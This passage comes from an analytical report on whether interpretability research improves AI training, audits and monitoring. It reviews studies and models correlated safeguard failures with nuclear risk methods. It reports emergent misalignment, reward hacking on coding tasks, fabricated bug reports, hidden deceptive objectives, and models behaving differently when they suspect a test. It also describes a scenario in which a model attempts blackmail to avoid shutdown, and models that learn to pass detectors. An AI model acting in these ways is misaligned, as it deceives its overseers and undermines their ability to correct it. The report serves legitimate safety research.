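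To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This dictionary had 2.1 million features, and the search went as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and record each feature's average activity.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
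3. Push the original model towards each feature and the misaligned models away from it, and keep the features that most strongly turn misalignment on and off.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most.

Ten features remained. The strongest is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. It separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had picked the feature by studying those same misaligned models.

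Two other results are stronger evidence. The feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. When the team mixed bad examples into good training data, the feature's activity rose with only 5 per cent bad data, but the behavioural test detected misalignment only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

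This improves on the baseline, at least for audits. But the baseline was a set of 44 prompts, and a language model that read the training data and flagged wrong answers might have found the bad examples with less effort. The measurement also comes after the model has trained on the data, so it doesn't screen the data in advance.

The feature seems unnecessary for repairing a misaligned model. Pushing the model away from the toxic persona suppresses misalignment, but so did 35 more training steps on secure code, which left 0.1 per cent of answers misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. A developer could use either kind of training without knowing that the feature exists.

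*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the possible objection that the toxic persona only describes misaligned models after the fact. It extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random sets of the same size. It also gathers results from groups that used other methods, one of which found that independently trained misaligned models converged on almost the same direction. These results strengthen the evidence for the finding but don't show how often a safeguard built on it would fail.

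Emergent misalignment is also a result about how training generalises, so it belongs to the science of deep learning as much as to interpretability. Wang and colleagues draw lessons from it for two safeguards. They advise developers to prioritise checking data used near the end of training, and they suggest an early-warning system that compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning. Neither recommendation is supported by failure rates measured at a working developer before and after adopting it.

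Another result about training has so far helped only with audits. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model by training only 3 to 25 per cent of the parameters in a small add-on. This brings out hidden behaviours that ordinary tests miss, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them, but training too few of the parameters or all of them does not. The method worked on models with planted behaviours and also exposed some that had arisen naturally in open-weight models. They did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, and they say its practicality remains an open question.

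### One readout for audits and training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies one line of research to both audits and training. It describes a small set of representations in Anthropic's Claude models that the models can put into words and also use for silent reasoning. Its tool for reading them, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

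To build the lens, they measure how a small change in the activation h at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix for each layer:

J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)].

The method multiplies an activation by J, rescales the result and applies the matrix the model uses to score possible next words, which produces a ranked list of words. The older *logit lens* leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer.

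In one audit scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But words such as *fake* and *fictional* appeared in the lens while it was reading the prompt, and in 71 per cent of runs its written reasoning identified the scenario as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model stated a suspicion fell to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

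This matters for the running example because an audit fails when auditors clear a dangerous model. Zero attempts in 180 independent runs would normally let auditors conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 1.7 per cent. With the model's awareness of being tested removed, the rate was 7 per cent. Auditors who only read the model's reasoning would usually have seen that it suspected a test, but they could not have known how much that suspicion affected its behaviour. Removing directions may also disturb other things in the network, so the 7 per cent figure does not estimate what the model would do in a real company. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

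The same research led to a training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts when nobody asks it to reflect. The team took partial transcripts of tasks, added a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the reflective answer. They tested the model without asking it to reflect.

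| Test | Score before | Score after | Score after, with the new representations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that an agent had fabricated | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Higher scores are worse. The last column links the improvement to the research finding, because most of the gain on fabricated bugs disappears when the team removes ethics-related directions that training had strengthened. The link is weaker for hidden instructions, because the same kind of removal also worsened the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48.

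The figures 0.38 and 0.05 are average grades, and a neutral answer counts as 0.5 in the role-play test, so they are not values of a and b for alignment training. The baseline is also the same model before the extra training. A fairer baseline would be a model given as much ordinary training on honest answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method can be used in training and has a plausible mechanism than that it improves on a simpler method.

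Monitoring is the least developed of the three uses. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest running it at scale to flag transcripts for review. They tested a simple score for test awareness based on two words, *fictional* and *simulation*. They compared it with another interpretability tool, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. The probability that a flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one was 0.853. If their sample was representative, a typical flagged position would rank below about 14,000 unflagged ones. The score is good enough for comparing sets of transcripts, but on its own it would give reviewers too many positions to check.

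### Models with a hidden objective

That other tool was the *natural language autoencoder*, developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second, shortened copy turns the description back into an activation. The team trains both copies to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original, so that the description has to contain whatever the activation encodes.

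The tool helped with two safeguards for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user not being a native speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In the audit before release, the tool also revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without saying so. The team then studied this systematically in separate experiments on Opus 4.6, using the tool to find signs of test awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

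Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the tool's descriptions also contain false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which further training does not reduce. They trust broad themes that recur across neighbouring words more than specific details, and they checked their case studies independently.

A harder test is to find something that the auditor does not know to look for. Marks and colleagues built a model for this test that acts as if the reward models used in training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. It exploits these supposed biases and conceals that it does so. In the original auditing game, teams with different levels of access tried to discover this hidden objective. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, which included documents planted to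 create the objective, and failed with one trained on other data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE does little more than find those documents.

In the developers' own tests of a recent interpretability tool, their agents outperformed baselines and could succeed without the training data. This is the most direct evidence that such a tool improves audits over the alternatives, although the tests covered only one model and were not independent. The outcome also depended on the layer, as descriptions of a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the reward models behind them.

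The Jacobian lens also found traces of this objective. The words *reward* and *bias* appeared among its top 25 words even for neutral prompts such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither word. When used to help an automated auditor, the Jacobian lens performed about as well as natural language autoencoders on four of six transcripts and clearly worse on the other two. This comparison favours the autoencoders because the answer key came from the autoencoder study.

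Part of this success may come from the way researchers plant objectives. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that models trained on synthetic documents are easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Marks and colleagues' model had learned about the biases from synthetic documents. Another of Gurnee and colleagues' test models learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words like *secretly* and *fraud* appeared in its lens after it had trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on the tasks. The lens may partly pick up what a model has read about rather than what it tends to do.

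AuditBench also suggests that auditors may not need to look inside the model. The most effective tools in its tests used auxiliary models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. The benchmark dates from February 2026, before the publication of natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, so its results don't cover either method. To improve on the benchmark's baseline, these methods would have to outperform the prompting tools on many models, not just one.

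### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

For a time, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main hope for understanding that would help with many tasks at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In 2025 the team reported a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were on track to solve ambitious problems, they should already let researchers do something new.

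The task was to detect user prompts with harmful intent, which a monitor might do. The baseline was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, including types of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's refusals) absent from the training set. They expected a probe that used a few SAE features to ignore accidental patterns and so work better on new data.

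The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE probes. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on the new data, where AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it fitted well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had evidently lost some of the relevant information, because a linear probe also did worse on activations they had reconstructed.

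SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful prompts in an early dataset were all instructions rather than questions, so a detector could score well by looking for question marks. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaned data, which slightly biases the comparison against SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion and matched even the data-cleaning benefit with simple methods. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but the researchers could not design a combination of SAEs and baselines that consistently outperformed a combination of baselines alone. The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. This is a reason to discount any interpretability result compared against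 a weak baseline, including several of the positive results above.

DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and turned to other topics, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models built to deceive. Other laboratories drew different conclusions. Wang and colleagues wrote that their work had made them more optimistic about SAEs, which had led them to the persona features faster than simpler methods. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still call SAEs a valuable tool. Kantamneni, who had doubted SAEs, later co-authored the work on natural language autoencoders, another tool for reading activations.

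These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Where developers have them, as with harmful requests, a probe takes little compute and is hard to outperform. When GPT-4o began giving malicious responses after training on insecure code, nobody had labels for a toxic persona, and researchers used an SAE to arrive at that hypothesis. Smith and colleagues also see a use for SAEs in exploring unexplained failures. SAEs are therefore more likely to have an advantage in audits, where the problem may be unknown, than in monitoring for known kinds of misuse. However, Bricken and colleagues found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting dangerous biology requests, which are a known kind of misuse.

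Whether the results count for or against delivery depends on the definition of R. They count against it if R = 1 means that SAEs isolate the concepts a model really uses. They count in favour if R = 1 means that researchers can read safety-relevant information from activations by some method, because the linear probe did so almost perfectly. But linear probes already exist, so an analyst who wants to value *future* research should count them in a, which reduces the gain still available.

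### Dangerous cases

None of these studies measures how often a safeguard fails against a model that could cause a catastrophe. Researchers planted most of the misaligned behaviours themselves or knew about them beforehand. Wang and colleagues call their audit relatively straightforward because the behaviour was already known, easy to provoke and produced by a brief fine-tuning run. The simulated blackmail comes closest to a dangerous case in an ordinary production model. It revealed a weakness of audits, but not how many dangerous models a better audit would stop.

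High accuracy on a test set is also weak evidence that a monitor will catch rare events. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.999 would still rank a typical harmful prompt below about 1,000 of every million harmless ones. If it could review only a few hundred prompts per million, it might miss the harmful one, even if whoever wrote it wasn't trying to evade detection.

Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for similar caution about their own tool, the lens. Well-practised behaviour can run without the representations that the lens reads, so a thoroughly trained deceptive habit might leave no trace in them. The lens also names only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a plan whose central idea has no such entry. They decline to claim that monitoring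 the representations the lens reads would be sufficient.

These objections are convincing against any safety case that depends on interpretability alone. They are weaker against an arrow from R, which requires only that b be lower than a. In the running example, each safeguard still fails one time in five after the research succeeds. A tool that misses many deceptive models can still justify an arrow if it catches some that other methods would miss and doesn't lead auditors to relax their other checks. It is not known whether current tools do this for dangerous models, and an analyst who enters 0.2 for b is making a judgement with only indirect evidence from these experiments.

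The table therefore leaves out dangerous cases, and its last column gives the strongest other claim each study supports. A dash means the study reports no test or use in that safeguard.

| Study | Training | Audits | Monitoring | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Suppress traits that fine-tuning introduced | – | Track traits | Use in two safeguards |
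| Wang and colleagues | Steering works, but so does ordinary fine-tuning | Feature reacts before behavioural tests do | – | Gain in audits over a modest baseline |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Less dishonesty after reflection training | Reveals the effect of test awareness | Tried on recorded transcripts only | Use in two safeguards; gain over the logit lens in audits |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Traced faulty data | Found unspoken test awareness and a hidden objective | – | Use in two safeguards; gain in audits on one model |
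| Kane and colleagues | – | Exposes hidden behaviours | – | Promise in one safeguard |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | – | Prompt-generating tools did best | – | Evidence for a strong simple baseline |
| Smith and colleagues | – | – | Linear probes beat SAEs | Evidence against a gain from SAEs |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | – | – | No consistent gain from SAEs in detection tasks | Evidence against a gain from SAEs |

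## Estimating the probabilities around the shared node

To use the running example for a real decision, an analyst must replace its invented inputs with ten estimates: the delivery probability *r*, the failure probabilities *a* and *b* for each of the three safeguards, and an uptake for each. Developers can measure part of *a*, because researchers can test today's audits and monitors on models with planted behaviours. The other numbers concern a result that nobody has yet, so they have to come from expert judgement, and their quality depends largely on the questions the analyst asks.

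### Defining delivery

A delivery probability needs a deadline, which is the date when a dangerous model could appear minus the time developers need to build the research result into their safeguards. If the deadline is uncertain, the analyst can average r over the possible dates. With r = 0.3 for a 2028 deadline, r = 0.6 for a 2031 deadline and even odds between the two, the average r is 0.45 and the risk is 0.0388.

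R also needs a test. "Interpretability is solved by 2029" has a date, but two experts who give it 10 and 60 per cent may disagree only about what "solved" means, and they could still disagree in 2030. A usable definition might require researchers to pass the following test by the end of 2029. An outside evaluator gives them 50 models they have not seen before. Using the models' weights and activations, the researchers predict which of five listed behaviours each model will show in situations they can't test, and they get at least 40 right. The best method that doesn't use weights or activations gets at most 30 right. The thresholds are arbitrary, but a referee could say afterwards whether R was 1 or 0.

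This test deliberately involves no audit or monitor. If R = 1 meant that audits had become reliable, b for the audit would be low by definition, and there would be little reason to expect the same event to improve training. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that any safeguard improves, and doubt about that belongs in b and in uptake.

Moving the threshold for success changes r, a and b together. In the earlier case, the research fully succeeds with probability 0.5, partly succeeds with probability 0.2 and otherwise fails, and partial success leaves each safeguard with a 0.3 probability of failing. A lenient definition that counts partial success gives r = 0.7 and an average b of 0.23. A strict one gives r = 0.5 and an average a of 0.36. Both come close to the exact risk of 0.0286. But an analyst who combines the lenient r with the strict b, and keeps a at 0.4, gets 0.0248, which is 13 per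 cent too low. This mismatch can easily occur if different groups of experts estimate r and b.

### Why marginal probabilities are not enough

Suppose the experts agree only that each of the three safeguards will fail with probability 0.3. The probability that all three fail could then be anything from 0 to 0.3. The lower limit of 0.027 given earlier assumes that the failures are associated. Without that assumption the probability can be 0, for example if exactly one safeguard fails in 90 per cent of cases and none fails in the rest.

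The analyst could try to narrow the range by asking an expert how likely monitoring is to fail if the audit has failed. In the running example the correct answer is 0.33, up from 0.30. Few people can judge probabilities that finely, and an expert who rounds to the nearest 0.05 will say 0.30 or 0.35. With r at 0.5, an answer of 0.30 implies a risk of 0.027 and an answer of 0.35 implies 0.0405, so rounding alone can make one estimate of the risk 50% higher than another. The answer also depends on why the expert imagines the audit failed.

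It is easier to ask how often the audit would clear a dangerous model if the research had passed its test, and how often if it had not. The answers, 0.2 and 0.4, differ enough for an expert to distinguish them and explain the difference. They also give a more precise estimate of the dependence. In the running example, a triple failure is 1.33 times as likely as it would be under independence. If the experts misjudge a by 0.05 for every safeguard, the estimated ratio would be between 1.22 and 1.44. By contrast, an error of 0.05 in the answer about monitoring after a failed audit could raise the ratio to 1.8 or push it below 1, which would wrongly imply that one failure makes the next less likely.

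Answering the easier question still leaves the risk imprecise. The same error of 0.05 in *a* can put the risk anywhere between 0.025 and 0.050, mainly because it changes how often each safeguard fails on its own.

### The case for few parameters

An analyst needs 55 numbers to describe ten safeguards by their marginal probabilities and pairwise correlations (ten probabilities and 45 correlations), but only 21 with a shared node (one r, ten a's and ten b's).

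| Safeguards | Marginals and pairwise correlations | Shared node without uptake | Full joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 31 |
| 10 | 55 | 21 | 1,023 |

The 55 numbers still don't determine how often all ten safeguards fail. Even with three safeguards, if each fails with probability 0.3 and each pair fails together with probability 0.10, the probability that all three fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. The shared node gives a single answer because it assumes that the safeguards have nothing in common except the research. If they also share a careless developer, the 21 numbers will give a precise answer that ignores this dependence. With only three safeguards, the node doesn't reduce the number of probabilities needed, since the whole joint distribution takes only seven. Its advantage there is that experts can estimate the probabilities it requires.

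Jackson and colleagues warn that modeling dependence explicitly can introduce parameters too uncertain to be worth adding. Participants in their workshop also doubted that more detail helps where data are sparse, because the results may depend on poorly supported assumptions.

This is a weak reason for leaving out R. Suppose the marginal probability is 0.3, r is 0.5, and the experts can say only that a exceeds b by 0.1 to 0.3. The risk then lies between 0.029 and 0.047. An analyst who drops the node because the difference is uncertain in effect assumes that the difference is zero, and gets 0.027. Estimating the value of the research requires r, a and b anyway.

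The warning does apply to refinements of the node. Giving each of ten safeguards its own uptake adds ten numbers, and pairwise correlations between those uptakes would add 45 more, but there is hardly any evidence for estimating either set. The warning also applies where dependence barely matters, as in the mixed system whose risk was 0.364 with the shared node and 0.363 without it. An analyst who only needs to know how safe a system is today can measure the current safeguards and leave out future research.

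### Shared doubt about the estimates

The analyst will also be unsure of r, a and b, and one mistaken piece of evidence can shift several of these estimates at once. The nuclear risk analysts George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to this problem, known as state-of-knowledge correlation, in 1981. EPRI notes that the NRC calls it "epistemic correlation".

The expected risk here is linear in r, so it depends only on the mean of r, not on how uncertain r is. An expert who is sure that r is 0.5 and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 should both report an expected risk of 0.036.

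Doubt about b is different because the formula multiplies the three b's together. Suppose b is either 0.1 or 0.3, with even odds, and the same value applies to all three safeguards. The mean of b is still 0.2, but the mean of b³ rises from 0.008 to (0.001 + 0.027) / 2 = 0.014, which raises the risk from 0.036 to 0.039. Even odds that a is 0.3 or 0.5 would instead raise the risk to 0.042, and both doubts together would raise it to 0.045.

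For two components, Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, writes the correction as

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X),

where X is the uncertain failure probability they share. For two motor-driven pumps, squaring the mean gives 0.000000019 and the correct figure is three times as high. For three pumps it is 15 times as high. Yet when Deng allows for actual common-cause failures of the two pumps, the result is about 160 times the corrected figure, so for these pumps shared causes matter far more than shared doubt. In the running example the two effects happen to be equal. R adds 0.009 to the risk that independent safeguards would have, and shared doubt about a and b adds another 0.009.

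In nuclear models, the correction often changes the total very little. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, attributes this to the many accident sequences that contribute to the total and to plant-specific data, which reduce the number of components whose estimates rely on a common pool of data. Neither reason applies to a model of three AI safeguards, where one combination of failures makes up the entire risk and every estimate of b relies on the same few interpretability studies.

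Uncertainty about r and b may also be correlated within a single programme. If the problem is tractable, researchers are more likely to deliver and the result is probably stronger. If r is 0.8 when b is 0.1, and 0.2 when b is 0.3, the risk is 0.035 instead of 0.039. The claim that only the mean of r matters therefore holds only if uncertainty about r is unrelated to uncertainty about a and b.

Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue in *Problems with correlated data* that the correction for components with a common data distribution is too conservative. They consider it more realistic to treat the data as uncorrelated, and expect even that to overestimate the failure frequency.

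Whether this carries over to b depends on the source of the uncertainty. Nobody knows how much a future theory of neural networks will reveal, and that uncertainty affects every safeguard at once. The uncertainty about how well the audit team or the monitoring team will use the theory is separate for each team. If each kind of uncertainty accounts for half the variance in b, the mean of the product is 0.011, midway between the two extremes. Wilson and Hunt's objection is a good reason not to treat all the uncertainty as shared, but using 0.008 would be too optimistic because it treats none of it as shared.

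### Estimates from sparse records

Alpha factors, the shares of failure events that involve one, two or more components, pose the problem of sparse data in a severe form, because analysts often have no record at all of the largest joint failures. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, take a group of four components with 36 recorded events. One component failed in 35 of them and two failed in the other. A Bayesian analyst combines such counts with a prior guess:

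estimate = (n + s × t) / (N + s).

Here n is the number of events of the given type, N is the total number of events, and t is the prior guess. The learning parameter s sets how many events the guess counts as.

Because the four components never all failed together, the estimate for that case depends entirely on the prior. With t = 0.005 and s = 10, the estimate is 0.001. A uniform prior, with t = 0.25 and s = 4, gives 0.025, which is more than 20 times as high. Troffaes and colleagues call the variation between priors "somewhat alarming".

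They address this by calculating with a set of priors and reporting the lowest and highest results. They suggest values of s between 1 and 10, and define both limits in terms an engineer can judge. The upper limit is the number of single failures needed to halve the highest estimate for a multiple failure. The lower limit is the number of multiple failures needed to halve the lowest estimate for a single failure. With the guess of 0.005, the share of events in which all four fail then lies between 0.00014 and 0.0011.

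A second example uses fictional but representative numbers. Two power lines failed 11 times in 12 years, including three times together, so the raw rate of double failures is 0.25 a year. National statistics suggest a lower rate, and combining them with the raw rate gives an estimate of 0.19 to 0.24 a year.

The analyst can apply the method to r as well, if there are comparable research programmes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of four such programmes delivered by its deadline, that prior guesses for r run from 0.2 to 0.8, and that s is 4. Then r lies between 0.23 and 0.53, and the risk between 0.035 and 0.051. With no comparable programmes, r stays between 0.2 and 0.8 and the risk between 0.019 and 0.053. The calculation keeps the analyst from presenting a convenient prior as evidence, though it doesn't supply missing knowledge. Which programmes the analyst counts as comparable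 may well matter more than the choice of s.

A uniform prior is also an unsafe way to express ignorance about a whole risk model. In one test in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019), a uniform prior implied a top-event probability of 0.9995 before any data, with a standard deviation of only 0.002, although the true value was 0.171. Five observations of whether the top event had occurred brought the average estimate down to 0.188, but analysts of catastrophic AI risk have almost no such observations.

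The same thing happens with ten safeguards when two analysts would both say they had assumed nothing about the failure probabilities. If one analyst treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each safeguard separately, the probability that all ten fail is 0.001. If the other treats every value as equally plausible for a single failure probability that all ten share, it is 0.09.

The 2019 paper instead uses experts' comparisons of events in pairs, an approach intended for cases where access to experts is limited. Someone who can't put a number on b may still be confident that a better theory would help audits more than it would help monitoring.

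### How AI risk modellers question experts

Current AI risk models already use the recommended kind of conditional question. Murray and colleagues, for example, ask how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest coding task its language model could solve. For the research node, the test that defines R would replace the benchmark task.

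They follow the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method. Experts estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the analysts aggregate the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The running example has ten numbers, so each expert would have to give 40 answers. The cyber models have tens of parameters, most of them estimated at about five capability levels. One model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

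Nine cybersecurity experts completed two rounds for one of the nine models that Murray and colleagues built. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is somewhat encouraging for the research node, which contains only probabilities, though part of the agreement follows from the scale, since a probability can't exceed 1. The redundant arrangement also magnifies disagreement. Two experts who put b at 0.1 and 0.3 differ by a factor of 27 on the probability that all three safeguards fail. In the study, disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder and the experts had to imagine more capable systems. For the same reason, estimates of b will probably vary more than estimates of a.

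The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. Averaging those two experts first gives b = 0.2 and a triple failure probability of 0.008. Murray and colleagues instead base each simulation run on a single expert, which preserves the state-of-knowledge correlation and gives 0.014. They recommend a common parent node for causes they can identify, such as an attacker's skill. They mention, but do not use, copulas for cases where no cause is known. Copulas are functions that tie probabilities together without a specified cause.

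There is little evidence that such answers are accurate. In one check, the team falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that he read carefully and knew his field as it is today, but it is little evidence that anyone can judge safeguards based on a discovery nobody has made. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and numbers for the research node would need at least as much caution.

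To save experts' time, they also had language models play the experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human ones but expressed less uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity when the model making the estimates has the same architecture as the system being assessed. This is especially a problem here because b for the audit is the probability that a dangerous language model passes it.

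Generalist forecasters could also provide estimates. Jackson and colleagues report that good ones may compete with specialists on some estimates, though participants doubted this holds for highly technical questions. Forecasters could sensibly estimate r, which resembles an ordinary question about whether a project will meet a deadline, while people who have run audits and monitors estimate a and b. Both groups would need the same written definition of R.

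### Sensitivity of the running example

Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for validation, because an error in an input matters less if the output hardly responds to it. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the redundant arrangement. Changes to a and b apply to all three safeguards. The last two columns compare each risk with the risk without the research.

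| Input | Expected risk | Reduction | Reduction in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0360 | 0.0280 | 44 |
| r = 0.3 | 0.0472 | 0.0168 | 26 |
| r = 0.7 | 0.0248 | 0.0392 | 61 |
| a = 0.3 | 0.0175 | 0.0095 | 35 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.0665 | 0.0585 | 47 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.0325 | 0.0315 | 49 |
| b = 0.3 | 0.0455 | 0.0185 | 29 |
| Uptake 0.6, each team decides | 0.0430 | 0.0210 | 33 |
| Uptake 0.6, one manager decides | 0.0472 | 0.0168 | 26 |
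| a is 0.3 or 0.5, shared doubt | 0.0420 | 0.0340 | 45 |
| b is 0.1 or 0.3, shared doubt | 0.0390 | 0.0250 | 39 |

Over these ranges, a has the largest effect on the risk and on the absolute reduction, which varies sixfold between a = 0.3 and a = 0.5. The percentage reduction depends most on r. If r were above about 0.79, however, an error of 0.1 in b would affect the risk more than the same error in a, because the safeguards would then usually have the research to support them. At r = 0.5, a developer who wants to know how safe its system will be gains most from better tests of its existing safeguards, and it can start on those before anyone knows whether the research will succeed.

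## Flawed results and capability gains from the same research

All the estimates so far depend on the assumption that a delivered result helps. But a theory of how networks form goals could pass its test and still be wrong in the situations that matter most. Developers who trusted it might be worse off than if they had no theory. Even a correct theory might help them build dangerous models sooner, or lead them to deploy such models more widely.

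### A third state for the research node

To include flawed results, the analyst gives R three states: no result, a sound result, and a flawed result that developers trust. If developers recognise a flaw, the result counts as no result, because nobody builds on it. Each safeguard's table gains a third row for trusted flawed results, with an illustrative failure probability of 0.6.

That is higher than the 0.4 without any result because people drop other checks when they trust a tool. A monitoring team with a deception detector may stop reading random transcripts by hand. Auditors who would otherwise have kept testing may clear a model because a readout of its internal states looks clean. Dung and Mai also worry that training a model by editing its internal representations could teach it to deceive better instead of making it honest.

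| State of the research | Probability | Each safeguard fails | All three fail | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No result | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.0320 |
| Sound result | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.0032 |
| Flawed result, trusted | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.0216 |

The contributions add up to a risk of 0.0568. When every delivered result was sound, the research cut the risk from 0.064 to 0.036. Moving a tenth of the probability from "sound" to "flawed" eliminates about three quarters of that reduction.

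The flawed state also makes the safeguards' failures more strongly correlated. Each safeguard now fails with an average probability of 0.34, so an analyst who assumed independence would report a 0.039 risk that all three fail, but the true risk is 45 per cent higher. After two failures, the next safeguard fails with probability 0.43, which is higher than if the research had never delivered. If all three fail, the probability that developers trusted a flawed result rises from 10 to 38 per cent.

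### The break-even share

Let φ be the share of delivered results that are flawed. On average, a delivered result stops helping when

(1 − φ) × 0.008 + φ × 0.216 = 0.064,

which gives φ = 0.056 / 0.208, or about 27 per cent. The delivery probability drops out, because the risk is 0.064 in any case when no result arrives. In the table one delivered result in five is flawed, so the research still helps, though not by much.

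If f is the failure probability with a flawed result, the general formula for three equal safeguards is

φ = (a³ − b³) / (f³ − b³).

The share of delivered results that can be flawed before the research stops helping depends heavily on f. It is 48 per cent with f = 0.5 and 17 per cent with f = 0.7. If a flawed result disabled every safeguard, the limit would be under 6 per cent.

Judged one safeguard at a time, the research breaks even when 50 per cent of delivered results are flawed, since 0.2 and 0.6 average 0.4. When between 27 and 50 per cent are flawed, the research makes every safeguard more reliable on average but the system less safe. At 40 per cent, a delivered result lowers each safeguard's average failure probability from 0.40 to 0.36 but raises the probability of a triple failure from 0.064 to 0.091. In the series arrangement, judging one safeguard at a time underestimates the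 break-even, which is 66 per cent.

### How a flaw spreads

A flaw can reach several safeguards through a concept that all the teams use. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in twenty programs written to do the same job. Only seven were similar faults shared by several programs, but such faults spanned as many as 14 programs. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to catch. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification, which every team had to interpret. Two faults are thin evidence, but the same mechanism applies readily to AI safeguards. If the training, audit and monitoring teams all use a definition of deception that omits one kind, all three will miss that kind.

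Shared tools can also spread flaws to the safeguards that rely on them. In a summary of an interview with Neel Nanda, Wiblin calls sparse autoencoders the field's biggest bet. Their disappointing results show misplaced confidence in a shared tool, but they are not an example of several safeguards failing together. Using a different tool for each safeguard may not be enough to prevent shared flaws. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that the most successful ones so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent information. If that assumption fails for some kind of computation, all of these tools could miss that computation.

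A shared test is perhaps the most direct route. If a developer trains a model against a detector and then audits it with the same detector, the model may pass the audit because it has learned to satisfy the detector. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) considers this the strongest concern about such training, since many researchers want to keep interpretability as a held-out test. He still wants more research on it, because nobody knows how easily training breaks these tools. He worries more about methods that keep refitting the detector during training, which might push the model towards representations that no simple detector can read.

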